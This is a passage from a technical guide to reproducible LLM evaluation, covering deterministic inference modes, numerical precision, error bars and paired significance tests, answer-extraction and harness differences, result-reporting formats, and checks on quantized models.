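SGLang and vLLM both built on this work. LMSYS announced SGLang's deterministic mode in September 2025 in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, which reported an average slowdown of 34.35% with two of SGLang's attention backends (interchangeable versions of the attention code). Slowdowns in individual tests ranged from 24% to 46%, and a third backend, Triton, was 45% to 55% slower. In 50 trials per prompt, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The developers recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

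The mode is still off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. It also works above temperature 0, because SGLang can derive its random choices from a seed that the user sends with the request. The same seed and input then give the same sampled reply, and a different seed gives a new one.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes that engine's mode as a beta feature. Support for hardware has widened. An earlier release of vLLM required NVIDIA's H-series or B-series processors, whereas the mode now also runs on older NVIDIA chips such as the A100 and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The documentation warns of a loss of speed but gives no figure.

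In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) timed their own deterministic engine against vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode on a simulated workload of AI agents. Vosti finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's mode but was slower than SGLang's.

On a shared server, a request that needs determinism can slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how a single such request forces every request in its batch through slower kernels, and reports a test in which the server's throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes reducing this overhead by padding batches so that the model always receives a repeatable shape. Most of the fast standard kernels then add numbers in the same order every time, and only a few operations need special treatment.

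Qin and colleagues also tested whether the existing modes work. They compared the complete list of next-token scores from pairs of runs that should agree, and counted a match only if every bit was the same. The runs differed in batch, in how the engine divided a long prompt, in whether it read a passage as part of the prompt or generated it token by token, and in whether it reused cached results. They made 784 comparisons for each combination of model, engine and backend.

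With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in all 784 comparisons with either of two backends. SGLang's did too with its FlashAttention 3 backend, but with Triton it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between reading a passage and generating it. With Gemma 3 4B, no combination matched in every comparison. The deterministic modes matched in between 209 and 447 of the 784, compared with 78 and 130 for the ordinary modes. vLLM's list of validated models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, so checking it would have given a user some warning. These figures overstate the practical problem, because a difference in the last bit changes the reply only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied.

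Vosti's outputs matched in every comparison, across seven models. Part of the evidence is a computer-checked proof, but it covers only one graphics processor with a fixed model, number format and software. The proof also doesn't show that the answers are right, since, as Qin and colleagues note, an engine that returned only zeros would be deterministic too.

### Different machines and number formats

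Batch-invariant kernels make a result repeatable on the same kind of machine, but many evaluators have to repeat it on different hardware. Yuan and colleagues measured how much different hardware changes the results. The final version of their paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025. They ran four models under vLLM with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (the L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32. FP16 uses as many bits as BF16 but keeps more digits and covers a smaller range.

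The table shows results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation of the twelve scores, in points. The length columns give the standard deviation of reply length in tokens, averaged over the questions.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
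| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The largest figures in the abstract, "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens, are standard deviations, so the gaps between the best and worst runs are wider. Twelve scores can have a standard deviation of 9.15 points only if the highest and lowest are at least six questions, or 20 points, apart. A small test exaggerates the effect, however. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

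The first two models in the table are reasoning models, and their long replies contain many more near-ties. On MATH500, at least two of the twelve runs of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B diverged from each other on 99.6% of the questions in BF16, 86.0% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32. The runs also diverged later in the more precise formats, after an average of 65 tokens in BF16 and 1,826 in FP32.

FP32 doubles the memory and running time compared with BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the engine uses it. All the arithmetic is in FP32, but memory use is 34% lower than with FP32 throughout. In their tests, fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged.

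Yuan and colleagues explain the cause differently from Thinking Machines Lab. They say the scheduling of parallel threads determines the order of addition, which would mean that a server could give different answers to the same batch. The lab quotes this explanation without naming them and rejects it, pointing out that modern kernels for running a model do not depend on which core finishes first, so an identical batch gives an identical result. The twelve configurations can't show which explanation is right, because they all differ in batch size, number of processors or processor type, and any of these would change the order under either explanation. The lab's repeated multiplication supports its own explanation, as do the engine comparisons by Pape and colleagues, who sent one request at a time and mostly got the same score from all twelve seeds.

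Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of operations fixed but don't make rounding more precise, so a different processor or software version can still change the result. They are needed to repeat a run on the same server. FP32 is more useful for repeating it on another machine, because it makes rounding errors so small that they seldom change a token, even when the order varies.

### Reporting a score with its uncertainty

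Most readers of a benchmark score need to know how far it might move if someone repeated the test. The usual measure is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing beside every score. For a test with n questions marked right or wrong and a share p of correct answers, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A model that answers half of the 30 AIME'24 problems correctly has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 points, so the interval runs from about 32% to 68%. At 70% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 198) = 0.033, or about 3.3 points.

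The formula assumes the questions are independent. In the multilingual test MGSM, each problem appears in several languages, so a model that fails it in one will probably fail it in others. When Miller accounted for this in real results, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Part of the error comes from the choice of questions, since another 30 problems might have been easier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise. The rest is prediction noise, which arises because the model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. If V is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between answers to the same question, then with K answers to each question

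SE = √( (V + W/K) / n )

More runs reduce only the second term. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, so that V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. For 30 questions, the standard error is 9.1 points with one run and 5.6 with sixteen. Reducing it below 5.3 requires more questions, regardless of the number of runs.

When two evaluators use the same questions under the same protocol, V cancels out of the difference between their scores, which then has a standard deviation of √(2W/(nK)). In Miller's example, this is 10.5 points if each evaluator runs the test once, 2.6 with 16 runs each and 1.3 with 64. A single sampled run of a 30-question test is therefore almost useless as a target for reproduction.

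The same arithmetic casts some doubt on another finding by Yuan and colleagues. They sampled AIME'24 answers at a temperature of 0.7 and compared average scores across six configurations. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B in BF16, the standard deviation between configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 with 64. They attribute this variation largely to limited precision. But in Miller's example, sampling alone produces 1.9 and 0.9 points, and with 64 runs FP32 varied more than BF16. The comparison is rough because AIME'24 problems may not be spread evenly in difficulty. Still, this test gives little sign that rounding added much to the ordinary randomness of sampling.

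Miller considers it a mistake to lower the temperature to make scores steadier, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose the model's chance of success is again spread evenly across the questions of a true-or-false test. At temperature 0, the model always correctly answers the questions it previously got right more than half the time, and always gets the others wrong. This removes the prediction noise but triples V from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce V. It can also change the average score. If the chances of success are spread evenly from one-third to 100%, switching to temperature 0 raises the score from 67% to 75% without any improvement in the model.

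### Comparing two versions of a model

Someone who has compressed a model or changed the engine wants to know whether the score has really fallen. Comparing the two standard errors is a weak test, because both versions answered the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison looks at each question separately. Let b be the number of questions that the original answered correctly and the altered version got wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. Both kinds of change are called flips. Questions on which the mark stayed the same carry no information about which version is better, so McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, leaves them out:

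χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the versions are equally good, this figure exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose the original gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the altered version gets 680, with 60 answers changing from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. Then χ² is 20²/100 = 4.0, just enough to count as evidence of a real drop. The standard error of the difference is roughly √(b + c)/n, or 1.0 point. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.1 points, and the two-point drop would look like noise.

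Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, prefer an exact version of the test that checks only for deterioration. If the model's underlying accuracy has not changed, each flip is as likely to be from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the chance that 60 or more of 100 flips are for the worse is 2.8%. They calculate that for a typical altered model, with about 50% accuracy and flips on 10% of questions, ignoring the fact that both models answered the same questions overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

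McNemar's test uses one score per question from each version. With several runs, an evaluator can average each version's scores on every question, calculate the difference d between the two averages, and use √(Var(d)/n) as the standard error of the mean difference, where n is the number of questions. For the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to distinguish them. Either pairing the results by question or averaging over runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

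Flips also occur when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, sampled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems at a temperature of 0.7. The two answers got the same mark on only 31 problems, so nine flips after compression would not be evidence of damage on that test. Kaplan recommends starting every comparison with two runs of the unmodified model. The true difference between these runs must be zero, so if the measured difference is clearly not zero, the test is faulty.

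### When a difference is small enough to ignore

Finding no significant difference between two versions does not show that they are equivalent, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. To support a claim of equivalence, the evaluator must choose an equivalence margin, m, before seeing the results. This is the largest change in score that they will treat as negligible. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of m or more and one to rule out a rise of m or more. This is done by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

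In the 1,000-question example, the interval runs from −3.6 to −0.4 points. The altered version fails with a margin of two points but passes with a margin of four, even though McNemar's test found a real drop, because a real difference can still be too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language than the other, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the margin of ten. A margin that wide would be hard to defend for a compressed model that its maker calls lossless.

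The number of questions needed depends on the margin and the flip rate, f, the share of questions that flip:

n = f × ( (1.645 + 1.282) / m )²

This gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the two versions are equally good. With a flip rate of 10% and a margin of two points, the test needs 2,142 questions, and halving the margin quadruples that number. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which reduces the number to 1,546 but also lowers the chance to about 60%, although the paper states 80%. At the same flip rate, the 30 questions of AIME'24 could establish equivalence only to within about 17 points.

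There is no agreed way to choose the margin m. Kaplan set it at 0.3 on a seven-point quality scale, as the smallest difference of practical interest. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats a compressed model as lossless if it stays within the original's own variation between runs. This avoids requiring the copy to be more consistent than the original. But a margin based on what users would notice is safer, because the variation between runs also depends on the size of the test. On 30 questions, it is so large that a badly damaged model could pass.

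### What more runs cannot fix

All of these formulas describe random variation around an average. If two setups have different averages, more runs only make the difference clearer. A thousand runs under Ollama's repetition penalty would have given a very precise estimate of the wrong average. The scoring rule can also shift the average. Singh raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% by extracting the answers from the same outputs with a different rule.

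Reported uncertainty rarely includes error caused by the setup, because evaluators usually repeat a test on only one setup. Estimating this error requires changing the setup, for instance by running the same questions on a second engine or another type of processor and comparing the results question by question. If the results differ by more than random error can explain, the next step is to compare the two protocols line by line.

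### Choosing a method

A deterministic mode is the right choice when the exact reply matters, such as when tracing a fault or checking that a change to the surrounding application has not altered the model's replies. The engine version and hardware have to stay the same. The evaluator should also confirm that the mode works for the model by sending a few prompts both alone and in mixed batches and comparing the replies.

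For a published score or a comparison between models, it is better to sample repeatedly at the model's intended temperature and report the number of questions, the number of runs and the standard error. Yuan and colleagues give the same advice to anyone with enough computing power, and recommend FP32 to those who can do only a single greedy run. An evaluator who uses SGLang's deterministic mode can also record the seed of each sampled run, so that a colleague with the same hardware and software can reproduce any reply that looks wrong.

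## Publishing test results that others can rerun

Two evaluators can publish different scores for identical model replies because they use different programs to find and check the answer in each reply. Verma scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B's replies to the GSM8K questions with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after "####", the marker that GSM8K's solutions put before the final answer, gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%, probably because many equals signs in worked solutions precede intermediate results.

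A benchmark score therefore needs more than an inference protocol before anyone else can rerun it. The evaluator also has to publish:

- the version of the dataset and the split, meaning which part of it they used
- the exact prompts, including any worked examples
- the extraction rule and scoring code, or the model that did the grading
- the number of runs
- the model's output for every question

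### How a scoring rule changes a ranking

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, for some time the best-known public ranking of open-weight models, counted an answer on its hardest mathematics test only if the reply ended with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The prompt contained five examples in this format, but some models ignored them. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the user ChuckMcSneed asked why that model scored so far below its base version. The leaderboard's staff replied that correct answers in any other format did not count.

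They later replaced the rule and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the average model was credited with solving 61 more of the 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because those models usually put the answer in a LaTeX box, which the old rule couldn't read. The old program also made mistakes after finding an answer, such as treating 0.333333 as different from 1/3. Hugging Face describes these problems as completely fixed, but one of its examples shows the new program reading a boxed 41 as 4, which may just be a typing error.

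If replies that break the required format are marked wrong, a single score mixes the ability to answer correctly with the ability to follow a format. This strict rule can be justified, since people who build software around a model need it to follow a format. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) separates the two abilities by publishing a parse rate, the share of replies in which the program could find an answer, beside each accuracy figure. On its civics questions, one model scored 93.9% when it had to box its answer and 20.8% under a protocol that searched the text for an option letter. In the second case, the model kept writing after it had answered, and the program once extracted the letter "W", which was not an option.

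Until 14 October 2026, the benchmark's public ranking used the boxed answer if a response had one and otherwise searched the text for an answer. This was meant to be charitable, but it gave the most lenient marking to the models that followed instructions least. A model that boxed 6% of its examination answers ranked two places above one that boxed 95%.

An extraction rule can also favour one version of a model over another. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) applied several published extractors to the same outputs from models before and after reinforcement learning, and found a median spread of 9.6 points between extractors. One extractor returned the whole reply when it found no box. The scoring program then read only the first character, so a reply that began with "Answer" counted as option A. The original models earned credit this way on 6.99% of their outputs and the trained models on 4.61%,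 which would make the gain from training look smaller than under a rule that treated both alike.

Sometimes a benchmark's creators don't specify which scoring method to use. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined tests that ask a model to rate a software vulnerability with a coded string. One published rule reads only the last line of the reply, and another takes the last such string anywhere in it. The two rules disagreed in 30.4% of cases where at least one found a rating. The evaluation code for another security test, RedSage-Bench, calculates three scores from the same replies without marking any of them as official.

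Even a measure with a standard formula can be ambiguous. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better:

perplexity = exp(L / N)

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compares two common programs that compute perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For Llama 2 7B, both programs started from the same total prediction error, but one averaged it over tokens and reported 5.47, while the other averaged it over words and reported 8.79. Someone who took the first figure from a paper and tested a compressed copy with the second program would think compression had severely damaged the model, even if it hadn't.

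### When another model does the grading

Essays, advice and long tasks have no answer key, so evaluators often use a second language model to grade the replies. The grader's version then matters as much as the scoring code does in other tests. When *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental health benchmarks, replaced retired GPT and Gemini graders with newer ones and regraded the same replies, the newer graders consistently gave lower scores.

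A benchmark's name may not identify its grader. *JudgeArena* (2026) lists GPT-4.1 as the default grader in Arena-Hard v2.0's configuration, whereas the official leaderboard used Gemini 2.5. Running the code as supplied therefore produces scores that aren't comparable with the leaderboard's. An open-weight grader is easier to preserve, but it needs its own inference protocol.

Grading can also add to the variation between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-using tasks, 23 times. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task were a random draw with a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points, so a single run gives very little evidence of which tasks the system can do. Some of the variation arises because the grader writes new marking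 criteria for each run. Saving and reusing the criteria would remove this source of variation, and reporting the number of runs would let readers judge the variation that remains.

### What an evaluation harness settles

An evaluation harness is software that loads a benchmark's questions, builds the prompts, sends them to a model and scores the replies. Three are widely used: lm-evaluation-harness, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI; HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM); and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute.

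In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running the test. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Model | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness | Original MMLU code |
|---|---|---|---|
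| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

Falcon 40B ranks first of these four under lm-evaluation-harness and third under the other two. The prompts differed slightly, for instance in whether "Choices" came before the options, but the programs also measured different things. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would have written something else. HELM required the model to produce the right letter. The harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together, by summing the log probabilities of their tokens. Long answers tend to get lower totals this way, so some programs divide by the number of tokens.

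EleutherAI's contributors then changed their harness to match the original code. A score labelled "MMLU, lm-evaluation-harness" could therefore be 48.8% or close to 63.6% for the same model, depending on the version. Pinning the version fixes the prompt wording, worked examples, extraction rule and scoring formula for a named test. An evaluator can also publish the prompts and the model's outputs. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) came with every raw prompt and prediction. It used the same five examples per subject for all models, and the same prompts for all except Claude.

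Fixing the version of each harness doesn't make scores from different harnesses comparable. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through specific versions of all three with the same nominal settings: BF16, greedy decoding, no worked examples and 300 questions. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The TruthfulQA gap arose because lm-evaluation-harness ranked the full answers by probability, while Inspect ranked the option letters.

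Such large gaps may not be typical. *dQwen3.5* (2026) retested other developers' models with its own harness, and the results differed from 18 published scores by a median of about two points. The largest differences were on programming tests, where the original developers had generated or processed the code differently. Dream-7B, for example, had a published HumanEval score of 57.9% but scored 44.5% in the retest.

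Even within one harness, the choice of settings can decide which model wins. Li and colleagues also tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 48 combinations of prompt, decoding method, number of examples and scoring rule. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, every possible ranking of the three models appeared under at least one combination. An evaluator who wants a particular model to win could therefore find a reasonable-looking combination that produces that result. To prevent this, evaluators should choose the settings before they see the results, as they should with the inference engine.

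### What a rerun can still get wrong

To test how well a recorded harness set-up works in practice, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM tests and compared the score for each question with the one HELM had published.

In one test, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the rerun and the original had no questions in common. Both used the same HELM recipe, source files and random seed. But HELM draws 1,000 rows from a table of candidates, and a newer version of pandas, a data library, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed selected different questions. All 1,000 question IDs still matched because HELM numbers questions by position. The researchers found the mismatch only because they had compared a hash of each question's text. When software selects the questions, the evaluator should therefore publish the selected questions or their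 hashes, as well as the seed and dataset name.

On a synthetic reasoning test, the published record for Pythia 6.9B contained only empty replies, all marked wrong. The model had produced text, but it began each reply with a line break. HELM used a line break as the signal to stop, so it cut everything that followed. The original run used Together AI's service, while the rerun used transformers and got usable replies. A reader who saw only the total score would have had reason to think the model was weak. In a third test, which samples at a temperature of 1.0, about 92% of the individual scores agreed between the original run and the rerun, roughly as expected from random sampling.

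Saved outputs made each of these diagnoses possible. They also let others make paired comparisons between model versions, which average scores alone don't allow, and apply a better extraction rule without rerunning the model.

### A common format for results

Harnesses store their results in incompatible ways. Inspect keeps the settings, package versions and replies in one log. HELM spreads them over several files, and lm-evaluation-harness saves individual replies only if the user turns that on. Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, is a shared format for such records and a public database of them. Its developers consulted about 150 researchers and wrote converters for all three harnesses. The format has five blocks:

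- **Source:** who produced the result, whether it comes from a direct run or from a paper or leaderboard, and whether the evaluator is the model's developer or a third party.
- **Model:** a standard name, and either the hosted service or the local inference engine that ran it.
- **Configuration:** temperature, output limit and other generation settings. Unknown values stay blank, so nobody mistakes a default for a recorded setting.
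- **Results:** the dataset, the metric, the score and any measure of uncertainty. The metric's direction and range are included because 0.31 is a good score for toxicity and a poor one for programming.
- **Individual items:** an optional companion file with each prompt, reply, reference answer and score, and the method of extracting the answer.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a record of one test. On 18 April 2026, the company Writer, acting as a third party, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking on GPQA Diamond. It used version 0.3.0 of its own harness, wasp, and ran the model with SGLang. The model answered 167 of 198 questions correctly, an accuracy of 0.8434. The questions came from the "train" split of the Hugging Face dataset reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond, a copy under a different account from the benchmark's own. A reader could not have guessed that source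 from the name "GPQA Diamond" alone. But the record gives no revision number for the dataset, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether the copy was later edited.

The format requires the harness, model, dataset, metric and score, but the generation settings and the individual items are optional. Even a required field can be uninformative, as in one record of a HELM run that gives the harness version as "unknown". When records conflict, the database keeps both. For example, LLaMA 65B has one MMLU result of 63.7 and another of 48.8, each labelled with its harness. Nobody can edit an accepted record, so each correction is a new record linked to the old one.

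### The Evaluation Cards audit

Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, combines these records with descriptions of models and benchmarks and shows what is missing. Reuel and colleagues used it to audit 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. They grouped the results into 50,461 entries, one for each combination of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one minimal reproducibility field.

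For an ordinary test, this check requires only the temperature and maximum output length. Agentic tests also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The output limit was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. No agentic entry included a plan or limits. Even the 3.5% of entries that pass may be impossible to rerun, because the check doesn't require the inference engine, chat template or extraction rule.

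In another respect, the figure makes reporting look worse than it is. Some multiple-choice tests compare probabilities and generate no text, so neither setting applies to them. A setting can also be in a paper or code repository but missing from the database. Pape and colleagues found a software environment file in about two-thirds of the code repositories they checked, which suggests that researchers publish more than these records contain.

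The same caution applies to the comparison between developers and third parties. Across the 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had reported results, the third parties' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields, and the developers' contained 0.0%. Developers do sometimes publish these settings, as Z.ai later did for GLM-5.3, so the 0.0% probably depends partly on how their scores entered the database. It is still a poor result, because developers know the settings best.

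Independent checks were rare, since 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 (51.9%) of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points on a percentage scale. For GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500, reported scores ran from 84.7% to 98.9%. The paper also reports that 7.2% of pairs with more than one reporter exceeded the threshold. This figure is much lower because it includes all of the roughly 900 such pairs, most of which evidently had no scores that could be compared.

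Not all of these disagreements come from different set-ups. The threshold ignores sampling error, and two single runs of a 30-question test will often differ by more than five points. Some of the scores being compared may also be for different models or benchmarks. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, their software had matched 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names. In one of their examples, one organisation reports 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro and another reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so these could be scores for two different models.

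The audit covers what contributors submitted and converters could collect, and it overrepresents English-language tests and the largest models. It fairly describes public result databases but is weaker evidence about everything evaluators have disclosed. In May 2026, 71% of the runs in Every Eval Ever came from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers.

### Whether anyone will fill in the form

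Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that long reporting forms are easy to ignore. They write that earlier checklists made evaluators enter the same information several times, and that few people used them. To address this, they use software to fill in most fields automatically from harness logs, leaderboards and existing descriptions of benchmarks, and they treat a partial record as valid. The site shows what is missing but gives no grade.

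Batzner and colleagues' own data support the objection. The field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained relies on voluntary disclosure, and nobody had filled it in. Automatic extraction has worked better, but it can't recover a setting that the source never recorded. On average across the database's 31 source formats, weighted equally, 100% of records include the model's name, but only 23% include the temperature and output limit. Accepting partial records made the database large, but also caused many entries to fail the audit.

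Saving the information during the run is the most promising approach, because it takes almost no extra work then. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* recommends publishing a dated document with the harness version, runnable code or a configuration file, the decoding settings and seeds, and the exact split and metric. With lm-evaluation-harness, this mostly means setting it to save individual replies before the run and uploading the log afterwards. The prompts and grader need a manual check, because a log may include a grading model's name but not its exact version.

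## Checking a model after compression

People who compress a model usually claim that the smaller version works as well as the original. Saved replies and scores from the original let people test that claim question by question. The average score alone is a poor test, because a compressed model can keep the same average while giving different answers, reasoning for longer or refusing fewer harmful requests.

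### Scale, round, restore

Most compression of language models is quantization. The software divides each number by a scale, rounds the result to an integer and stores the integer. To use the number, the engine multiplies the integer by the scale again. If x is the original number and s the scale, the stored integer q and the restored number x̂ are

q = round(x / s)

x̂ = s × q

Suppose a 4-bit format stores the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04 as integers from −7 to 7. A scale of 0.1 maps the largest weight to 7. Dividing the weights by this scale gives 7, −3.2, 1.1 and 0.4, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying by the scale restores the first three weights as 0.70, −0.30 and 0.10, but the smallest becomes 0. An 8-bit format that uses integers from −127 to 127 maps the largest weight to 127, and the same steps restore 0.70, −0.320, 0.110 and 0.039.

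One large weight can cause large rounding errors in the other weights that share its scale. If the first weight were 7.0, the 4-bit scale would have to be 1, and the other three weights would all round to zero. This is why 4-bit formats keep a separate scale for each small group of weights. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) gives 32, 64 and 128 weights as common group sizes. With smaller groups, a large value affects fewer weights, but there are more scales to store.

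### Weights, activations and the attention cache

A label such as W4A16 means that the model has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the intermediate values it computes from its input. Compressing only the weights reduces the memory they use and the time needed to fetch them, but the processor still calculates in 16 bits. If the activations are also compressed to 8 bits, the processor can do the multiplications in 8 bits.

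Activations are harder to compress than weights because they change with every input and a few are up to 100 times larger than the average (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024, *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*). One remedy is to calculate a new scale for each token while the model runs. Another, SmoothQuant, scales down the large activations and scales up the corresponding weights to compensate.

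The attention cache, or KV cache, stores the engine's results for earlier tokens. It grows with the conversation and can take up more memory than anything else on long inputs. Its format is usually an option in the command that starts the engine, so a provider can compress the cache without changing the weight files or telling customers.

Pruning removes weights or whole layers, and a pruned model needs the same checks as a quantized one. Kübler and colleagues tested a pruned and retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B that scored 2.6 points below the original, with flips on 21% of the questions.

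### Calibration data

Plain rounding needs no data, but the more accurate methods first run sample text through the model. GPTQ uses this text to adjust the weights so that rounding errors in a layer's output partly cancel. AWQ uses it to find and protect the weights that most affect the output. If the sample is unlike the text the model will process in use, these methods preserve accuracy on the wrong kind of text.

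Lian and colleagues measured the effect of calibration data on a 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model. The compressed model averaged 28% accuracy and about 30,000 reasoning tokens per question when calibrated on Wikipedia text, and 65% and 12,000 tokens when calibrated on mathematical reasoning written by the original model. The original model scored 73% with 8,500 tokens. The tests included mathematics, which favored the mathematical calibration data, but anyone compressing a model who knows how people will use it can also choose calibration text to match that use.

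Calibration matters less at higher precision. Kurtić and colleagues found that random tokens were good enough as calibration data for an 8-bit integer version of Llama 3.1 8B, but larger models and 4-bit versions needed real text. Quantization-aware training trains the model with the rounding already in place. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, it reached 68% with 9,500 tokens but required another round of training.

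### What an average can hide

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a measure of how far a compressed model departs from its original. In tests of six quantization schemes on seven tasks, accuracy stayed within two points of the 16-bit model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

Suppose that 70 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 50 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, and 12% of the answers have flipped. McNemar's statistic is (70 − 50)²/120 = 3.33, which is below the usual 5% threshold of 3.84. But the one-sided exact test that Kübler and colleagues prefer gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would count as a deterioration at the same level. Because the two tests can disagree, whoever modifies the model has to choose one in advance. The 90% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −3.8 to −0.2 points, so the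 modified model would fail an equivalence test with a margin of two points.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the many new right answers after compression to the model's lower confidence when it is wrong. On MMLU, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's top two options was 0.76 when it answered correctly and 0.43 when it answered incorrectly. A small disturbance is more likely to reverse the order of two options when the gap is smaller, and 4-bit GPTQ changed 9.5% of the wrong answers but 3.7% of the right ones. Some of the wrong answers became right, which offset the right answers that became wrong.

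Kübler and colleagues object to using the flip rate as a test of damage. Rerunning Llama 3.1 8B, or changing its engine or hardware, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers. An FP8 version flipped 8.7% with no loss of accuracy, while an FP8 attention cache flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. They are right that the number of flips can't distinguish these two cases. But that number still matters to anyone whose application relied on particular answers, so anyone who modifies a model should report both the number of flips and their direction.

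A flip rate of zero can also mislead, because a test can't reveal damage if the original model is only guessing. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, ran five models in six formats on four tests. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the two smallest models scored 62.2% in every format with no flips, because they answered "True" every time.

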